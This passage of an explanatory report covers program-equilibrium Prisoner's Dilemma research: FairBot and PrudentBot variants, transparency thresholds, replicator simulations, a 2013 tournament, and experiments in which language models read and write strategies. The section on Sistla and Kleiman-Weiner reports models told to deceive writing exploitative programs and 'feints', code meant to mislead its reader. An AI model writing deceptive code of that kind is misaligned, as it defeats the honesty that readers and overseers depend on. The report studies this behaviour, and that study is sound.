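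Each program receives a probability for each of the eight candidates, instead of its opponent's code. Candidates that resemble the real opponent get higher probabilities. Duclaux and colleagues measured resemblance by counting the opponents against which two programs make different moves and by comparing the structure of the two programs' source code.

*Transparency* is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no questions, so a transparency of 0.5 means that the information replaces one and a half of those questions on average.

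A program's *caution* is the total probability it requires before it cooperates. The program works out which of the eight candidates it would cooperate with, adds up their probabilities, and cooperates if the total is at least its caution. For example, a DUPOC with a caution of 0.8 cooperates if the total is 0.85, even if its opponent is actually DefectBot. DUPOC can therefore get −1 here, unlike the original.

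Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria for transparency levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The table shows the lowest level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Resemblance in behaviour | Resemblance in code |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1.0** | 1.00 | 1.00 |

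With a caution of 0.8 and resemblance in behaviour, both players defect in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47. An equilibrium with full cooperation appears at 0.48 and remains at every higher level. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

Some of this sharpness comes from the design. The probabilities change gradually, but each program switches from defecting to cooperating as soon as the total reaches its level of caution, so a small change in information can reverse its move. At these levels of caution, cooperation never disappeared again as transparency increased, which is a more informative result. Duclaux and colleagues don't prove this in general, and they note that extra information changes what every program does, so it could in principle upset an equilibrium.

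More cautious programs need more information to cooperate. At a caution of 1, they need complete transparency, because at any lower level of transparency every candidate, including DefectBot, keeps some probability. Measuring resemblance by code allows cooperation with less information when caution is low, while measuring it by behaviour does so at caution levels of 0.8 and 0.9.

The researchers also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. At or above the threshold, every population reached full cooperation. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges when resemblance depended on behaviour. At a caution of 0.9, for example, populations with a transparency between 0.34 and 0.37 cycled among CUPOD, DUPOC, EBot and TitForTatBot without ever settling. Across the three ranges, both players cooperated only about 20%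 of the time.

These thresholds assume that programs can't prove within their budget that certain other searches of the same length fail. Whether they can is an open question, which also affects the limited PrudentBot. If they can, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. More cautious programs can then also cooperate fully in some ranges of low transparency, lose that possibility as transparency rises, and regain it at a higher level.

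## Tournaments and populations that mix the two kinds

FairBots refuse to cooperate with defectors, but they don't penalise programs that cooperate unconditionally. In a population of FairBots, a CooperateBot gets 2 in every game, the same as a FairBot. CooperateBots could therefore become common by chance, for example if copying errors remove the proof search from some programs. DefectBots could then enter the population and get 3 from each CooperateBot they meet. On this objection, FairBots are stable only until CooperateBots have replaced enough of them, and the population eventually ends in mutual defection.

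CliqueBots don't have this problem, because they defect against any altered copy. PrudentBots have a milder version of it. If a fraction p of an otherwise cooperative population are PrudentBots, a CooperateBot averages 2 − 3p, so CooperateBots' share of the population shrinks whenever PrudentBots are present. But until CooperateBots appear, FairBots earn as much as PrudentBots and could replace them by chance.

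### After the DefectBots arrive

Replicator dynamics, the standard model for such questions, can test the last step of the objection. Programs meet at random, and a program's share of the population grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. Let c, f and d be the shares of CooperateBots, FairBots and DefectBots.

| Program | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2(c + f) − d |
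| **FairBot** | 2(c + f) |
| **DefectBot** | 3c |

DefectBots earn more than FairBots when c is more than twice f, so the objection is right that drift can let them in. But FairBots earn 2df more than the population average, so their share never falls. CooperateBots always earn d less than FairBots, so the ratio of CooperateBots to FairBots falls as long as DefectBots are present. Once that ratio is below two, DefectBots lose ground to FairBots and eventually die out.

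The table shows what happens when a trace of DefectBots enters a population of CooperateBots and FairBots.

| FairBots at the start | DefectBots at their peak | FairBots at the end | CooperateBots at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 18% | 55% | 45% |
| **5%** | 89% | Over 99% | Under 1% |

When there are few FairBots, the population goes through a long period of defection before it recovers. The recovery depends on some FairBots surviving. In this model their share can become tiny without reaching zero, but in a real population of a few hundred programs, chance could eliminate the last FairBot. DefectBots would then take over. A FairBot that appeared later would get 0 against them, the same as they get against each other, and would gain an advantage only by meeting another FairBot.

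### Eight programs and a thousand starting populations

Duclaux and colleagues ran the same kind of model with the payoffs used here and the eight programs from their study of partial information, but let each program read its opponent's full code. DUPOC, with a large proof budget, takes FairBot's place. The table gives each program's average payoff when all eight are equally common, then its payoff against CooperateBot and against DUPOC.

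| Program | Average, all equally common | Against CooperateBot | Against DUPOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC** | 1.88 | 2 | 2 |
| **TitForTatBot** | 1.63 | 2 | 2 |
| **OBot** | 1.38 | 2 | 0 |
| **CooperateBot** | 0.88 | 2 | 2 |
| **CUPOD** | 0.88 | 2 | −1 |
| **EBot** | 0.88 | 3 | −1 |
| **DefectBot** | 0.75 | 3 | 0 |
| **DBot** | 0.00 | 3 | −1 |

A program can invade a population of CooperateBots if it scores more than 2 against them, as DefectBot, DBot and EBot do. None of the eight programs scores more than 2 against DUPOC. OBot can invade a population of TitForTatBots because it defects while TitForTatBot cooperates.

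The equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate and get 2, and in the second, both always defect and get 0. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which each player submits CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with probability 1/3 and EBot with probability 1/6. Both players then cooperate in 11/18 of games and average 1.5.

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DUPOC with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of these equilibria. To see where 1/9 comes from, suppose a player submits CooperateBot with probability c, TitForTatBot with probability t, and DUPOC otherwise. An OBot would average 2c + 3t, which can't exceed the 2 that cooperators average, so the probability of DUPOC must be at least (1 − c)/3. As before, c can't exceed 2/3, or DefectBot would gain, so this lower bound is smallest when c is 2/3,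 where it equals 1/9.

Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 starting populations at random, and every one reached full cooperation. CooperateBots survived in 962 of them, always alongside DUPOC. CooperateBots earn a below-average payoff when all eight programs are equally common, but the programs that exploit them do badly against DUPOC and disappear. DUPOC's final share of the population ranged from 15% to 100%.

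To check how much this depended on the choice of programs, the researchers repeated the analysis with three other sets.

| Set of programs | Populations reaching full cooperation |
|---|---|
| **Seven, without CUPOD** | 100% |
| **The original eight** | 100% |
| **Ten, with two "troll" programs added** | 97.5% |
| **Twelve, with CIMCIC and DIMDID also added** | 100% |

Each troll cooperates with every program except one. The troll that defects against DUPOC gives DefectBot a payoff of 3 and DUPOC a payoff of 0, so it helps defectors and weakens the program that keeps them out. In 23 populations, nearly every agent was still defecting when the simulation ended. CIMCIC solves this problem because it makes the same moves as DUPOC against the original eight programs, but the troll cooperates with it.

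In the main results, DUPOC also benefits from failing to find a proof that DBot and EBot will cooperate, since it gets 3 from each of them as a result. Whether such proofs fit within its budget depends on the unsolved bounded consistency problem. If they do fit, DUPOC and these programs cooperate instead. Under that assumption, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation, and the rest were still defecting at the end.

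These simulations don't settle the drift objection, because the model has no mutation. Once every surviving program cooperates with every other, all of them earn 2 and their shares stop changing. In reality, random changes could raise the share of CooperateBots until it passed 2/3. The results show that many populations reach full cooperation, but not that they stay there. The three-program calculation suggests that they could recover from an invasion as long as some conditional cooperators remained. How often the conditional cooperators would die out first depends on population size and mutation rate, which neither calculation includes.

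### A tournament that random programs won

Duclaux and colleagues took DBot, OBot and EBot from a tournament held on LessWrong in 2013. The organiser's report, *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013), lists 21 entries written in the programming language Scheme. Each program played one round against each of the others after receiving its opponent's source code. The top three programs ignored that code and chose their moves at random.

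When each pair plays only one round and several programs choose at random, scores depend a lot on luck. Three entrants submitted identical CooperateBots, which scored 24, 26 and 28. A reader therefore ran the whole tournament another 100 times, and the rankings changed.

| Entrant | Behaviour in the first run | First score | Average of 100 more runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quinn** | Cooperated only with the CooperateBots | 33 | 37.1 |
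| **selbram** | Always defected | 34 | 36.2 |
| **Margaret Sy** | Random, defecting about 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| **THE BLACK KNIGHT** | Random, with even odds | 36 | 32.5 |
| **rpglover64** | Random, with even odds | 38 | 32.0 |
| **Three CooperateBots** | Always cooperated | 24 to 28 | 26.1 |

Programs that almost always defected replaced the random programs in the top two places. Another reader looked at the programs that had cooperated with selbram's and found that all but two would always have cooperated with DefectBot. These programs cooperated regardless of what the opponent would do, so defecting was the right response to them. The CooperateBots finished 16th to 18th.

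The rules let each program read its opponent's code without penalty, but few entrants used this well. Most who tried had their program simulate the opponent's to see what it would do. Almost 20% of the entries were random, and simulation doesn't work reliably against a random program, which may cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. Some programs also had bugs. One crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that itself ran other programs, a common design among the more ambitious entries.

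Many of the ambitious entrants had also expected sophisticated opponents and tried to outwit them, but much of the field was simple. The entrant whose program crashed had started from PrudentBot's design, then removed the check for defection against DefectBot, fearing that other programs would punish it for exploiting CooperateBots. With three CooperateBots in the field, the entrant later thought this had been a mistake. Quinn wrote a program that cooperated with CooperateBots, hoping to trick programs that tested for this.

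The people who submitted CooperateBot had strategic reasons too. One had read the discussion beforehand and expected other programs to cooperate with a CooperateBot but fail to cooperate with each other. Another had tested many of the proposed strategies in Python, where CooperateBot did fairly well, and didn't know Scheme well enough to write anything more complicated.

The tournament is weak evidence about FairBot. The leading programs didn't search for proofs, and the scores depended on a field with many random programs, three CooperateBots and no plain DefectBot. A second round with the same entrants might have gone very differently, since someone could easily write a program that detects random opponents and defects against them. Mennen was disappointed with the results and undecided about holding another tournament, having found no rule change that would make effective programs easier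 to write.

### Language models as readers and writers of programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave several language models the source code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. To stop the models from relying on names and comments, the researchers also prepared one version of the programs without comments or informative class names and another in which every name was a meaningless string.

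The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time on the version without class names and 84.2% when all names were meaningless. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict, as they had been for the entrants in 2013. These were 2025 models, so newer ones would probably do better.

This accuracy is well above the two-thirds that a signal needed in the previous section to make cooperation worthwhile, but the test was easier than the problem a conditional cooperator faces. A CooperateBot and a program that retaliates will both cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates, so a correct answer doesn't distinguish them. A conditional cooperator needs to know how the opponent will treat *it*, and PrudentBot also needs to know how the opponent treats a defector. The programs in the test also came from a public research library and weren't written to deceive a reader.

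In a second experiment, two copies of the language model Kimi-K2 wrote programs that played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. The copies then read each other's code and wrote new programs, and this process was repeated ten times. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some copies simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The experiment also included the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

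Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the programs:

- **Cooperative instructions** mostly produced defences against the opponent's previous program. These programs sometimes copied the opponent's ideas and rarely tried to exploit it.
- **Deceptive instructions** produced the most attempts at exploitation. They were also the only ones that often produced feints, meaning code written mainly to mislead its reader.
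- **Payoff-seeking instructions** produced a mixture of defence and exploitation, depending on the opponent.

All three types generally earned the most when their opponent had cooperative instructions. The other two types exploited the cooperative one, but only moderately. The model instructed to be cooperative was not a CooperateBot, since its programs included defenses against exploitation.

The programs themselves analysed their opponent's code most in the first of the ten matches and much less afterwards. The model could read the opponent's last program between matches, and each new program could respond to the opponent's moves during play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and moved towards variants of tit for tat. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a single encounter, where a program has no earlier moves to respond to and only the opponent's code to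 analyse.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs in a replicator model. In the Coin Game, the payoff-seeking type took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, depending on its starting mixture. The populations contained only these three types, one language model wrote all the programs, and each pairing had ten independent runs. They note that the language model may have learned strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma from its training data. Lin and colleagues, working independently, also had language models write programs in response to an opponent's code, but tested them on coordination and foraging tasks, where there is less to gain from betrayal.

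### Strategies written in plain English

If a language model has to interpret the code anyway, players could submit a description of their strategy instead. In Glass's *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), one player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally with a recipient or keeps them all. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' written strategies and applies the dictator's strategy to the recipient. Every strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including itself.

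The two roles together form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Glass assumes that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so sharing costs the dictator 0.68 and gives the recipient 3.43, about five times as much. The ratio in the payoff table used here is three. The nine strategies finished in this order:

| Strategy | When it shares | Score | Shares with Generous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | The recipient would share with it | 59.06 | Yes |
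| **Cooperation coalition** | The recipient is cooperative but not too generous | 59.01 | No |
| **Chivalry** | The recipient would share with an unconditional cooperator | 57.65 | Yes |
| **Conditional cooperator** | The recipient follows a norm of reciprocity | 56.30 | No |
| **Anti-exploiter** | The recipient seems kind or cooperative | 55.62 | Yes |
| **Universalizability** | Copies of the recipient would share with each other | 55.62 | Yes |
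| **Intelligence** | The recipient's decisions depend on whom it faces | 52.86 | No |
| **Generous** | Always | 48.08 | Yes |
| **Selfish** | Never | 40.43 | No |

Mirror is Rubinstein's rule, which doesn't specify what two copies will do when they meet. The language model acting as judge had them cooperate, on the grounds that a strategy based on reciprocity is meant to be cooperative. Mirror's success therefore depends partly on a charitable interpretation of its strategy. When Glass repeated all 81 decisions with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, their decisions matched the original judge's in 79 and 78 cases, respectively.

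Generous, the CooperateBot of this game, came eighth, mainly because three of the conditional strategies take from it. If those three had shared with it and nothing else had changed, it would have scored about 58.4, close to the top. Two of the strategies that exploit Generous finished in the top four, whereas the programs that exploited CooperateBot in the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues died out.

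### Punishing the generous or protecting them

Glass describes the same gap that the drift objection relies on. Two of the nine strategies address it in opposite ways.

The cooperation coalition punishes unconditional cooperators because they help defectors. Each coalition member that takes from Generous lowers its score by 3.43, so Generous falls behind even when there are no defectors. This is close to Danielson's argument for driving out unconditional cooperators, but the coalition also punishes some conditional strategies that it classes as too generous.

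Chivalry protects unconditional cooperators by punishing anyone who would exploit them. An exploiter gains 0.68 from each Generous player but loses a 3.43 share from each Chivalry player, so Glass calculates that exploitation is worthwhile only if there are more than about five unconditional cooperators for each protector. TitForTatBot follows the same rule in code. The rule is an alternative to Danielson's policy of removing CooperateBots, since it penalizes agents that exploit them.

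Chivalry and the coalition's strategy were both designed to support cooperation by cooperating with cooperators but not with defectors. Yet they defect against each other, Chivalry because the coalition exploits Generous, and the coalition because Chivalry is too generous.

Glass also modelled populations in which better-scoring strategies become more common. With strong selection, about 80% of 2,000 random starting populations ended with equal proportions of Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator, and almost no Generous players, who cooperate unconditionally. The other 20% ended with Mirror, Chivalry, Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous, with Generous making up 17% of the population. Total welfare is almost the same in both cases because nearly everyone shares.

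Protection sustains itself in this pool only if sharing gives the recipient more than four times what the dictator gives up. At the ratio of three used in this report's payoff table, only the outcome that eliminates Generous is stable. Protection also disappears if enough players care about total welfare and not just their own payoff. Always sharing ranked eighth out of nine even for a group of altruists trying to maximise everyone's total payoff, because self-interested players responded by adopting strategies that exploited it.

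These results depend heavily on which nine strategies Glass included. Cooperation coalition shared with only three strategies, counting itself, but seven shared with it. Chivalry was the only conditional strategy that retaliated. If one more strategy had withheld its share, the coalition's score would have fallen by 3.43, enough to move it from second place to sixth. Glass reports the equilibria as results for this pool, since adding a strategy can change which ones survive. The game also assumes that players follow the strategies they publish, so it doesn't test what happens when someone publishes Mirror and plays Selfish.
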